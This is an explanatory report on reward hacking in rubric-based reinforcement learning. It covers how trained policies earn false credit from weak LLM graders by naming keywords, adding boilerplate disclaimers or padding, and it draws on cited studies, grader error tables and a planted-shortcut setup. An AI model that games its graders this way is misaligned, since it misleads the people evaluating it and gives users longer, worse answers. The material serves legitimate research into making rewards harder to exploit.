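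A grader needs some knowledge of the subject to tell an explanation from a mention. Nagl cites work in which judge models without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions the models could answer themselves. If the same holds for rubrics, a weak grader may accept "antibiotics and warfarin can interact" as an explanation because it can't reliably identify what a full explanation would include.

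The error rates fit this account. Within the GPT-5 family, the rate of wrongful credits in science is 4.1% for the full model, 8.4% for mini and 13.0% for nano. The smaller models do not have higher rates of wrongful refusals. *LLMs as Assessors* also reports that more capable models are more reluctant to call a document relevant.

However, a grader's size alone doesn't determine how often it wrongly gives credit. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly credits 5.7% of science criteria, while the nominally larger Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credits 31.0%. Reasoning may matter as much as knowledge, since the GPT-5 and GPT-OSS models work through a problem before they answer and GPT-4o-mini does not. The comparison involves only a few models that differ in many ways, so it can't show which difference matters.

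Giving the grader the right answer does not always help. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for the board that hears appeals over public contracts. A judge model that had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37. Three judgments is a very small sample, and the criteria may have had no way to penalize a fatal error, in which case the rubric was also at fault.

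LLM judges sometimes give credit to responses that contain no keywords to match and no explanation to misread. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often judge models accept such near-empty responses, nicknamed "master keys", on problems with a definite answer. The researchers also trained a judge that resisted them and still scored 95% and 87% on two public benchmarks of ordinary responses. Training can therefore largely remove false credit, at least on this simple task, which is evidence against treating every such error as a built-in limit of model graders. A rubric grader has the harder job of deciding whether a fluent sentence about INR monitoring contains enough to earn credit.

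## When does a criterion ask for no more than a mention?

Answer B, the thin warfarin reply, kept four of the twelve points even under a strict grader, because two of the criteria required only a mention. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria to find out how much of a training rubric requires only a mention.

### What the criteria require

The group used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria, written for 500 prompts, by what the grader must check. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither class. In the physicians' criteria for HealthBench, presence criteria carried 76.1% and absence criteria 22.5%.

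The table lists each category with a typical criterion. The last three columns show the share of each category's weight that the answers earned before training, the share after training, and the change, for the medical policy trained with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The figures average the verdicts of several judges on each criterion, so the gains are mostly not false credit. Some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the before and after figures because of rounding.

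| Category | Typical criterion | Weight | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| Entity enumeration | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
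| Safety disclaimer | Advises consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Style and communication | Uses clear, jargon-free language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| **All presence criteria** | | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
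| **All absence criteria** | | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

Only topic mentions and safety disclaimers can clearly be satisfied by a bare mention, and together they carry about 12% of the weight, so the 90.2% is not the share of the reward that a bare mention can earn. A list of three symptoms takes slightly more, though three words may be enough. Specific assertions carry half the weight and require an actual statement. For example, an answer that mentions plasma volume without saying what happens to it fails the criterion in the table.

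An assertion criterion requires only that a particular sentence appear somewhere in the response. For example, a policy can put a required sentence about pregnancy in a list of facts unrelated to the user's question and still earn full credit.

The individual rows are approximate. For example, the classifier put one HealthBench criterion under entity enumeration, but that criterion requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions, which has little in common with listing three symptoms. The division between presence and absence is probably more reliable than the categories within it.

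### Why the cheap criteria gained most

Safety disclaimers gained almost three times as much as specific assertions. This may be partly because the policy can't see the rubric, and a criterion about consulting a doctor is likely for almost any medical question. Topics are also fairly predictable, but to meet an assertion criterion, the policy has to correctly state the particular fact in the rubric.

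The categories also started at different levels, so some had more room to rise. Dividing each gain by the share unmet before training corrects for this. On that measure, the policy gained 47% of the missing credit for disclaimers, 36% for topic mentions, 25% for enumerations and 16% for assertions, so the order is unchanged.

Another of the group's experiments supports the idea that guessing what the criteria require is the hard part. When the group put the full rubric into the untrained policy's instructions, the three reference graders gave its responses 75% of the available points on medical prompts, compared with 25% when it saw only the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model could therefore already write most of what the criteria required, once it knew what that was. This isn't surprising for criteria like the one on plasma volume, which contains its own answer and can be met by restating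 it.

How easily a policy can satisfy style criteria doesn't fully explain their gains. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a policy can satisfy them with long, heavily formatted answers, but these criteria gained only 5.7 points. Clear language depends on the whole answer, and a policy can't add it in a closing line as it can a disclaimer.

The same goes for absence criteria. Adding a sentence can't help an answer meet a criterion against false statements, and each added sentence is another chance to break it. But empty answers can still pass these criteria. "INR monitoring is important during treatment" is true, so Answer B would pass a criterion that forbids medical errors.

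The reward rose by 13.5 points overall. When each gain is multiplied by its weight, specific assertions account for about 6 of those points, enumerations for about 3, disclaimers for about 3 and topic mentions for less than 1. The criteria that were easiest to satisfy improved fastest, but they carried too little weight to account for most of the increase.

The pattern also nearly disappears on HealthBench, which the group used only for testing. There the same policy gained 8.6 points on both topic mentions and specific assertions, and 10.8 on disclaimers. One explanation is that the policy had learned what its training rubrics tended to contain, and the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench were harder to predict.

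All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They followed the same prompts through training and found that the share of presence criteria met correlated with answer length (0.53), while the share of absence criteria met did not (about zero). Comparing each prompt only with itself removes the effect of some prompts being harder than others. It doesn't show that presence criteria caused the longer answers, since answer length and the share of presence criteria met both rose over the same period of training. Testing that would require training policies on rubrics with a different mix of criteria, which they list as a next step.

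### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

If a rubric rewards the wrong things, even a grader that applies it carefully should sometimes favor the worse answer. To test this, the group showed the three reference graders answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained under the strong grader, once with the rubric and once without.

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither version of the panel tied, the judges chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

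The judges working without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters on average, and conciseness fell much further than anything else. The judges' instructions probably contributed to this result. The judges were told that an answer which "lists many items but gets several wrong" should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The factual correctness scale also counts errors, so a long answer loses marks even if it is no less accurate per claim. In the group's data, answers that met more presence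 criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

Still, many people who ask a medical question would share the judges' preference, because an answer with six mistakes is worse to act on than one with two, regardless of the error rate.

The reversal is good evidence that the rubrics reward something other than overall quality, but weaker evidence that they reward mentions in particular. No dimension on the scale measures depth of explanation, and the completeness score, which thin answers might have lowered, went up. The judges may have been objecting to sound but unwanted advice, like the material in the long clinical answers described earlier, rather than to keywords mentioned without explanation.

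On HealthBench, the judges' verdicts with and without the rubric were closer. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on about 68% of the prompts without ties, and without it they preferred the untrained model on about 57%. The physicians' rubrics may have matched the judges' unaided opinion better because they have more absence criteria. But the policy's answers to these prompts were also shorter, at around 3,400 characters, so the judges had less to object to.

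A second group, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), later found the same kind of decline in *Eat Your Precision* after training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with a different grader. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 10.6% of comparisons, and in 22.1% on HealthBench. Ryu and colleagues took their judging instructions from the earlier study, so any bias in those instructions would affect both results.

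They describe the fault in terms from information retrieval. The weighted share of criteria met measures recall, meaning how much of the wanted content an answer contains. A rubric reward usually does not measure precision, meaning how much of the answer's content was wanted and correct. The policy therefore risks almost no penalty by adding a keyword, since the keyword can only add to recall.

### How such criteria get written

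Nobody sets out to write a rubric that a keyword can satisfy. Several sensible habits lead there anyway.

Criteria that ask only for a mention can result from generating rubrics from good answers, as *RubricHub* (2026) did for the rubrics used in both of these studies. It merged drafts from several models and then made the criteria harder. The paper reports about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and the rubrics for medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each. A model can turn each point in a good answer into a criterion beginning with "states", "lists" or "mentions". A good answer is far less useful for deciding what to forbid, because it doesn't contain the mistakes that other answers will make. Mahmoud and colleagues make a similar point about rubrics in general, that an author can list the facts and disclaimers that should appear but can hardly list every way an answer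 might mislead.

Another habit is splitting criteria into small parts. The guidelines for rubric writers in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) require each criterion to cover a single point, and advise breaking up most criteria that contain "and". This helps with grading, since graders often wrongly give credit when an answer meets only half of a compound criterion. But splitting can also remove the connection between the parts. For example, "explains that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and so raises the risk of bleeding" becomes one criterion about breakdown and another about bleeding. An answer that puts the two facts under separate headings meets both, and the user may never learn that one causes the other.

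The same guidelines require a criterion to contain whatever the grader needs to know. They reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and approve a version that includes the name Ottawa. The second version stops a weak grader from passing an answer that names Toronto, but it is still a criterion about a mention.

The guidelines also advise that the model should fail about half of the criteria, so that the rubric isn't too easy. The table of categories shows that this offers little protection against criteria that a mention can satisfy. Before training, the policy missed 65% of the credit for topic mentions and 74% of the credit for safety disclaimers, so both kinds would have looked suitably hard by this rule, but they were the quickest to learn. A criterion's failure rate before training measures how often the policy happens to omit something, and training can change that without making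 the policy any better at medicine.

Teachers wrote rubrics like these long before language models existed. *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) includes parts of the mark scheme for a postgraduate course at the University of Sydney. One question asks for the options for managing a patient, and the scheme gives "1 mark for each" of four that the student mentions, including non-invasive ventilation and intubation. This does little harm in an exam because other questions ask the student to elaborate on non-invasive ventilation, or to justify a choice of rescue technique and say how the evidence supports it. Students who know only the names of the options therefore earn few marks. A training rubric that keeps only the first kind of item loses that safeguard.

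Developers are under some pressure to keep criteria that ask only for a mention, because dropping the criteria on which graders disagree tends to leave a checklist. Jade and Yartsev had ChatGPT mark 557 answers and compared its marks with those of a human expert. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.21 on checklist items, 0.07 on items that asked students to evaluate evidence and 0.04 on items that required analysis. Agreement was poor on all three, but ChatGPT was generally harsher than the human marker, so false credit doesn't explain the disagreement.

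### How often whole rubrics reward a surface feature

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) tried to catalog the ways rubrics go wrong. Experts working in threes criticized 85 rubrics from five collections, and the group refined its list of faults until new rubrics stopped adding to it. One of the eight faults in the first published list, "Hackable", applies when an answer could easily earn a top score by inflating a surface feature, such as length, the number of bullet points or repeated keywords, without getting better. The paper's example of a bad rubric gives five points for at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons, without checking whether any are relevant. Its example of a good rubric gives a point for each of five study tips, provided that no tip repeats another and each includes a concrete example of how to apply it.

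The experts found this fault in none of the human-written rubrics and in 13.3% of the model-generated ones. The percentages in the comparison fit a sample of 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, which would mean that four generated rubrics had the fault. If authorship made no difference, all four would still be generated rubrics about one time in eight. The sample didn't include RubricHub.

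Thirteen percent would also be a poor estimate of how many criteria a mention can meet, because the label applies to whole rubrics. A rubric with five keyword criteria and one demanding criterion might not get the label, since the demanding criterion would keep a thin answer from getting the top score. In training, the policy would still earn the points for the other five by mentioning the keywords.

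The experts agreed with one another about this fault in 93% of pairwise comparisons, so people can recognize it, but GPT-5.2 did not. Qi and colleagues gave it the definitions and examples of every fault and asked it to label 50 new rubrics. It did not correctly identify a single case of this fault, so its F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right, was zero. Indirect signals, such as whether several models using the rubric preferred the same answers, reached an F1 of 0.40 at best, even though the group had picked the most favorable threshold on the test rubrics themselves.

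A revised version of the paper is more encouraging, though it tests something easier. The group started with sound rubrics for 60 tasks and had a model rewrite half of the criteria so that each depended on a surface feature, such as a keyword or a heading. They then had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge whether each criterion was essential to the task. Average ratings dropped sharply, more than for any other fault they introduced, and the drop also appeared with a panel of other companies' models.

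The two results are compatible. A model told to write a criterion about headings will produce one that looks odd to an expert. "Names INR monitoring" looks reasonable, and a panel would probably call it essential because INR monitoring is essential. The problem is that a response can meet this criterion with only a mention, and the panel's question doesn't address that.

### Two criteria rewritten

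*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model that writes the criteria that a rubric must not be merely a checklist of "whether A is mentioned". It recommends criteria that test whether the parts of an answer work together, for instance whether a causal link holds or whether an intermediate step supports the conclusion.

Two criteria from earlier in the report show what such a change involves. The first is from the rubric on treating acidic blood, and the second is the safety criterion about consulting a healthcare provider, applied here to the warfarin question.

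| Original criterion | Thin sentence that meets it | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the laboratory values indicate severe acidosis | "His laboratory values indicate severe acidosis." | Uses the severity of the acidosis to justify the size of the first dose |
| Advises consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action | "Consult a healthcare provider before taking any action." | Gives a reason specific to warfarin for calling the prescriber before the first antibiotic tablet |

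Neither thin sentence meets its rewritten criterion. To earn the points, the first answer has to connect the laboratory values to the dose, and the second has to say something about warfarin. Each rewrite is still a single criterion, so the grader has no second part to overlook.

The rewritten criteria are harder to grade. A program could almost check the original versions by searching for a phrase, but the new ones require judging whether a stated reason really is one. Weak graders often get this wrong. If GPT-4o-mini is the training grader, it might still give credit for the same thin sentence, even though that sentence no longer meets the criterion.

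### When the mention is the substance

Some criteria should continue to require only a mention. If a user describes crushing chest pain, the most useful thing an answer can contain is the instruction to call an ambulance. A criterion that checks for this instruction already checks for the substance, and also requiring an explanation of heart attacks would reward the policy for delaying the user.

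The physicians who wrote HealthBench seem to agree that safety advice deserves credit. It carries 18.6% of the weight in their rubrics, more than twice its share in the RubricHub sample. A typical criterion requires the answer to advise "speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation". So a heavy weight on such criteria isn't in itself a sign of careless rubric writing.

The policy's credit for disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but judges working without a rubric rated its answers slightly lower for safety than the untrained model's. Many of the added disclaimers may have been boilerplate. They may also have had little to improve, since the untrained answers already averaged 5.76 out of 7, and an ordinary question about a mild rash may gain nothing from a line about seeing a doctor.

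The ambulance and rash cases differ because of the user's situation, so the same wording can be right in one rubric and too weak in another. Weights can reflect some of this difference. In the Sydney mark scheme, naming an option earns one mark, while explaining how the evidence supports a choice earns up to four.

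## Why does training favor the mention over the work?

The policy's input doesn't include the rubric, so when the policy names INR monitoring in a warfarin answer, it can't have copied the term from a criterion. The reward is a single number for the whole answer, so it doesn't identify which criterion earned the credit. Yet over a few hundred training steps, the policy's answers increasingly contain the kind of text that criteria reward.

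### Habits that pay on many prompts

Training can favor the mention over the work even when it doesn't target any criterion, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. A habit that slightly raises reward on most prompts gets thousands of small updates in the same direction, while a particular fact, such as how plasma volume changes in pregnancy, is reinforced only on the few prompts that concern it.

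Many of these habits are easy for the policy to produce. It can name the tests and drugs that usually come up with a topic, put a heading over each part of the answer, and close by telling the user to see a doctor. The medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues gained fastest on disclaimers like that last one. Template criteria strengthen the effect because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" everywhere, whatever the summary contains. The rubric also stays the same throughout training, so a shortcut that works once keeps working.

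Some rubrics repeat a requirement. In one experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tagged 11.3% of its medical criteria as duplicates. A sentence that meets a repeated requirement earns points for it more than once.

A policy could also learn the habit of giving reasons for its advice, and that would be a good habit. But the habit doesn't ensure that the reasons are correct. They have to be true of the particular drug and patient, and a policy that learns to explain one drug interaction may still get the next one wrong.

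### A fixed price for each criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the incentive as a matter of price. If pₖ is the probability that the policy meets criterion k, the expected reward under the weighted share is

E[R] = Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ

Meeting a criterion adds its weight divided by the total weight to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. In the paper's example, a correct triage decision (a judgment of how urgently the patient needs care) and a reminder to stay hydrated add the same amount if their weights are equal. A small model often gets the clinical reasoning for triage wrong, but it could already write the reminder before rubric training.

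In the car-accident rubric, an answer earns eight of the 233 points, or 3.4%, for repeating that the pain came after an accident. The criteria that the researchers group under recognizing an emergency total 59 points, so an answer that failed all of them could still score 0.75.

This explains why the policy has no reason to prefer the triage decision, but not why it would neglect that decision. The formula doesn't include how hard each criterion is to meet. Expected reward is highest when the policy meets every criterion, so a policy that can write both the decision and the reminder would earn more by writing both. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of where training ends up.

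GRPO can reinforce only what appears in its samples, so how strongly it reinforces an item depends on how often the policy already produces it, as well as on how many points it earns. In the simplest model, an item adds d points when it appears, and a single parameter sets its probability p through the logistic function. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that parameter is d·p(1 − p). With invented numbers, a name worth 2 points that the policy already writes 30% of the time has a gradient of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. An explanation worth 5 points that the policy gets right 1% of the time has a gradient of 5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.05. The gradient is about eight times larger for the name, even though the explanation is worth more than twice as many points.

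At that rate, about 92% of groups of eight answers, the size used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, would contain no correct explanation, so the weight of the criterion that requires one couldn't affect the update. Partial progress doesn't help much, since a strict grader gives no credit on a yes/no criterion until the answer meets all of it.

One of the paper's experiments fits this account. The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria they had tagged as critical (13.5% of the total) and set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. After training, the policy scored 25.3 on the physicians' held-out criteria, compared with 26.0 under the original weights and 54.1 for the untrained model. In the invented example, tripling the weight of the explanation would raise its push only to 0.15, still far below the push for the name. Changing how the reward combines the verdicts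 helped much more.

These runs also put little penalty on extra text. The reward fell for length only after an answer passed 4,096 tokens, and the average trained answer, though long, was probably well short of that. The main runs also left out the KL penalty, a common term that discourages a policy from drifting away from the untrained model.

### One name in a group of four

The warfarin rubric shows how one mention can determine a training update. Naming INR monitoring and advising a call to the prescriber each earn 2 of the rubric's 12 points. Suppose the policy writes four answers and a strict grader scores them. All four advise the call, but only one names INR monitoring.

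The rewards are 4/12 for that answer and 2/12 for each of the others, with a mean of 0.208 and a standard deviation of 0.072. GRPO standardizes these rewards into advantages. The answer with the name gets (0.333 − 0.208) / 0.072, or about 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each.

In a group of four answers, the highest advantage GRPO can assign is 1.73. An answer that barely beats three tied answers gets this advantage, and so does a perfect answer beside three worthless ones, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GRPO then makes the whole winning answer more likely, including the parts that earned no reward.

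The update is also the same whether or not the answer deserved the credit. Suppose the extra text were "Be alert to any warning signs" and a lenient grader gave it the three points for listing warning signs. That answer's reward would be 5/12, the other three answers would each get 2/12, and the advantages would again be 1.73 and −0.58.

The result changes if one answer does the work. In the right half of the table, the fourth answer also explains the bleeding risk, which is worth 5 points.

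| Answer | Reward, no explanation in group | Advantage | Reward, one explanation in group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names INR monitoring and advises the call | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.33 | +0.12 |
| Advises the call | 0.17 | −0.58 | 0.17 | −0.86 |
| Advises the call | 0.17 | −0.58 | 0.17 | −0.86 |
| Advises the call, and on the right also explains the risk | 0.17 | −0.58 | 0.58 | +1.59 |

Answers that explain now get almost all the reinforcement, and answers that only give the name get very little. Training favors them only when no answer in the group explains anything, but that is true of most groups if the policy rarely gets an explanation right.

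Training can keep favoring mentions even after every answer includes the same ones. Once every answer names INR monitoring, a criterion that requires only that mention no longer separates them, and training could start to favor answers that give the explanation and the warning signs. But a rubric with 30 criteria usually has another term the model can add for points. A lenient grader is a bigger obstacle. If it accepts "Antibiotics and warfarin can interact" as an explanation, an answer that really explains the danger earns the same five points, so the update doesn't favor it.

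### Editing answers to see what pays

If the reward gives credit for keyword mentions, the effect should show before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this with edits that resemble what trained policies do. The table gives the medical results, in points on a scale of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
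| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Compared with the paraphrase, which gives a baseline for noise, only naming an item made much difference. The interval around the 7.3 is 5.9 to 8.7. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its most important recommendation but gains a bare mention of an item scores about six points higher.

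Some of the small score changes have innocent explanations. An answer about a fever already contains the word "fever", so naming the topic again may not have been able to raise the score. Deleting the key recommendation may have lowered it only slightly because the advice also appeared elsewhere in the answer, or because the grader inferred it from what remained.

According to the appendix, the naming edit added text to the end of the answer that named an item from the checklist. The paper doesn't print the instructions that produced the edits, so it isn't clear how much text each one added. The medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each, so a criterion of average weight is worth a little over three points, and a gain of 7.3 points is about two criteria. The added text may have included more than one item that earned credit, or the rubrics may have had overlapping criteria. Some of the gain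 may also have been false credit.

Because the names came from the checklist, the experiment measures how much reward a correct guess earns. A policy in training has to guess the names, but a wrong guess loses almost no reward. The needless test, for example, barely changed the reward because no criterion forbade it. A policy can therefore name ten tests to match the two in the rubric.

The extra names make answers worse for the reader. The researchers also wrote a fixed criterion requiring an answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The training grader failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and 81.7% after an edit added rubric terms to them. The grader was too harsh, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro found about half of a sample of its failing grades on the unedited answers unwarranted. Still, the increase suggests that the grader could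 detect the padding but that the ordinary rubrics had no criterion for it.

The researchers repeated the test in three other domains. The last column of the table shows how the appropriateness score changed after training. For this score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged answers on four general criteria, such as dealing with the main request first and avoiding repetition.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance | Appropriateness after training |
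|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Medicine had the largest reward for mentioning a name, and its answers declined most after training, as the incentive argument predicts. The other domains don't follow this order. Science had no reward for names, yet its answers declined more than those in dialogue, probably because real but unneeded material was still rewarded there. Such material was rewarded about as much in writing as in dialogue, yet the writing answers improved, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test is more reliable for measuring what a reward favors than for predicting how a trained policy will behave.

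A policy also has little reason to work the material into its argument, because listing it at the end is easier and earns about the same reward. In medicine, adding the material at the end raised the reward by 41.4 points, and placing the same material inside the answer raised it by 40.3. Only 35 cases allowed a fair comparison, and the added text made the answers much longer, but the two placements also came out about a point apart in science.

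### A planted shortcut

With ordinary rubrics and graders, it is hard to tell when a policy has found a particular shortcut, because many are available at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training setup with one known flaw added to the reward. Two graders, both running on Qwen3.5-27B, read each answer. One scores it against the rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature, which earns a bonus of 0.5. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

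The lexical bias is the closest to keyword mention, and it rewards different wording in each dataset. On VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, it rewards "empower" and related words. On HealthBench, it rewards closing phrases like "feel free to ask". Other runs reward self-praise, a polite or reassuring closing, or a rigid three-part structure.

The table gives the step at which hacking began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer (rubric score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a weaker answer has it. A value of 1 means no association.

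| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" closing | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Features that appeared about as often in good answers as in weak ones spread early, while self-praise, which appeared mostly in weak ones, spread late. The researchers' explanation is that training on the rubric score already reinforces whatever good answers contain. It doesn't reinforce a feature found mainly in weak answers, and may even discourage it.

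The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the odds ratios are noisy. For the "feel free" closing, the ratio was 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87 in three runs that differed only in the size of the bonus, so the gap between 0.91 and 1.09 in the table means little. The contrast between self-praise and the rest is more reliable.

The onset step also marks only when the feature becomes common, and the rubric score need not fall at that point. The researchers date the step from two signals, the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature. The gap is the average bonus, so both signals measure how common the feature has become.

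Two of the eight settings, polite closings on VerInstruct and the three-part structure on HealthBench, produced no hacking. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce them. That agrees with the formula d·p(1 − p), under which even a large bonus has almost no effect on a feature the policy hardly ever writes.

How easily the model can write a feature seems to affect how fast the feature spreads once it starts to spread. When asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rewarded words in all 300 attempts and the three-part structure in 66% of them. In training, the "feel free" closing went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, whereas the three-part structure took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. But ease of writing doesn't explain when a feature starts to spread, since the model produced self-praise in 95% of attempts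 when asked, yet adopted it last in training.

The lexical shortcuts also hurt performance. The policy that learned "feel free" scored 44.4 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. On a separate test of instruction following, the "empower" policy scored 27.3, below both the policy trained without the bonus (33.3) and the untrained model (31.7).

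Because the researchers know what the bonus rewards, CHERRL gives good evidence that a policy of this size will take up an irrelevant word when the reward favors it, and that this can happen within about a hundred steps. It can't show how strongly ordinary graders favor such words, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus. The "feel free" closing took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0. A bonus of 0.5 equals 50 points on the scale of the editing test, which found an effect of 7.3 points for a bare name. The study did not test a bonus close to 0.07, which would match that effect.

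Unlike a natural keyword, the planted word "empower" earns a bonus on every VerInstruct prompt, so it resembles a template criterion more than one like "names INR monitoring". No criterion requires the word, so the bonus is neither false credit nor credit for a criterion that a mention meets. Natural keywords tend to accompany good answers, since an answer that explains the warfarin interaction will almost always name it. If the pattern in the odds ratios holds more widely, natural keywords could spread sooner than planted ones, although their smaller reward would slow them down.

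In the clinical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which had no planted bonus, the policy's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. But that score also reflects padding and buried advice, so it doesn't show when bare names began to appear.

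## How often has this been found in rubric-trained models?

Three studies have counted false credit in models trained on rubrics. In each, a stronger grader re-read answers that a first grader had already marked, and the researchers counted the criteria that only the first grader passed. Late in training, roughly half to three quarters of the credit was false when the first grader was weak, and 15% to 28% was false when it was strong.

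The studies use different denominators, so their percentages can't be compared directly. They also count every kind of false credit, not just credit for mentioning a criterion without fulfilling it.

### The exploitation rate

Any grader makes mistakes, even on answers from an untrained model. To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at new credits. Every 25 steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader passes it now and failed it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three reference graders reject:

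E = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, Nₖ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and Jₖ is 1 if all three reference graders reject it. The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt.

Suppose that at one check the policy's warfarin answer only tells the user to call the prescriber, and at the next check the policy gives Answer B, the one with four headings. The lenient grader passes Answer B on all four criteria. The earlier answer already had credit for the call, so the new credits are for the explanation (5 points), the warning signs (3) and the INR (2). All three reference graders reject the explanation and the warning signs, so the exploitation rate is 8/10, or 80%. If one of them accepted "Be alert to any warning signs", the rate would fall to 5/10.

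The group calls its figures lower bounds because it doesn't count a credit as wrong if even one reference grader supports it. But a new credit doesn't always mean that the policy learned something. The policy writes a new answer at each check, and an uncertain grader may fail one version and pass the next.

| Training grader | Subject | False share of credits before training (estimate) | Exploitation rate during training |
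|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 31% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 44% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% | 15–21%, no rise |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 17% | 19–28%, no rise |

The estimates in the third column are calculated from the graders' error rates on untrained answers, assuming as before that those answers met 30% of the criteria. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, false credits were 10.3% of all verdicts and correct credits about 23.2%, so 10.3/33.5, or 31%, of its credits were false. The estimates match the last column only loosely because they leave out weights and count a credit as false when a majority of the reference graders rejects it.

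Even so, the two graders clearly differ. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate during training stayed fairly close to the estimate, as would happen if the policy kept receiving the grader's ordinary mistakes. Some of these may not be mistakes, because good graders disagree on some criteria. By the same arithmetic, if each reference grader's medical credits were judged by the other two, about 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's would be false, as would 4% to 5% of GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's. A rate of zero therefore isn't a realistic target.

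### Why the rate rose

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose by 26 points in medicine and 12 in science and then stayed high. The policy may have learned to write text that this grader wrongly passes. Or it may already have earned credit for every criterion it could meet. Any new credits would then be false, so the rate would rise even if the policy had learned nothing about the grader.

Under the second explanation, the reference graders' scores would level off, but in the weak-grader runs they peaked partway through training and then began to decline. The policies' answers also grew, in medicine to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B, and in science to 2.4 and 1.6 times. Running out of easy criteria may account for part of the rise, but the policy was also adapting to the grader.

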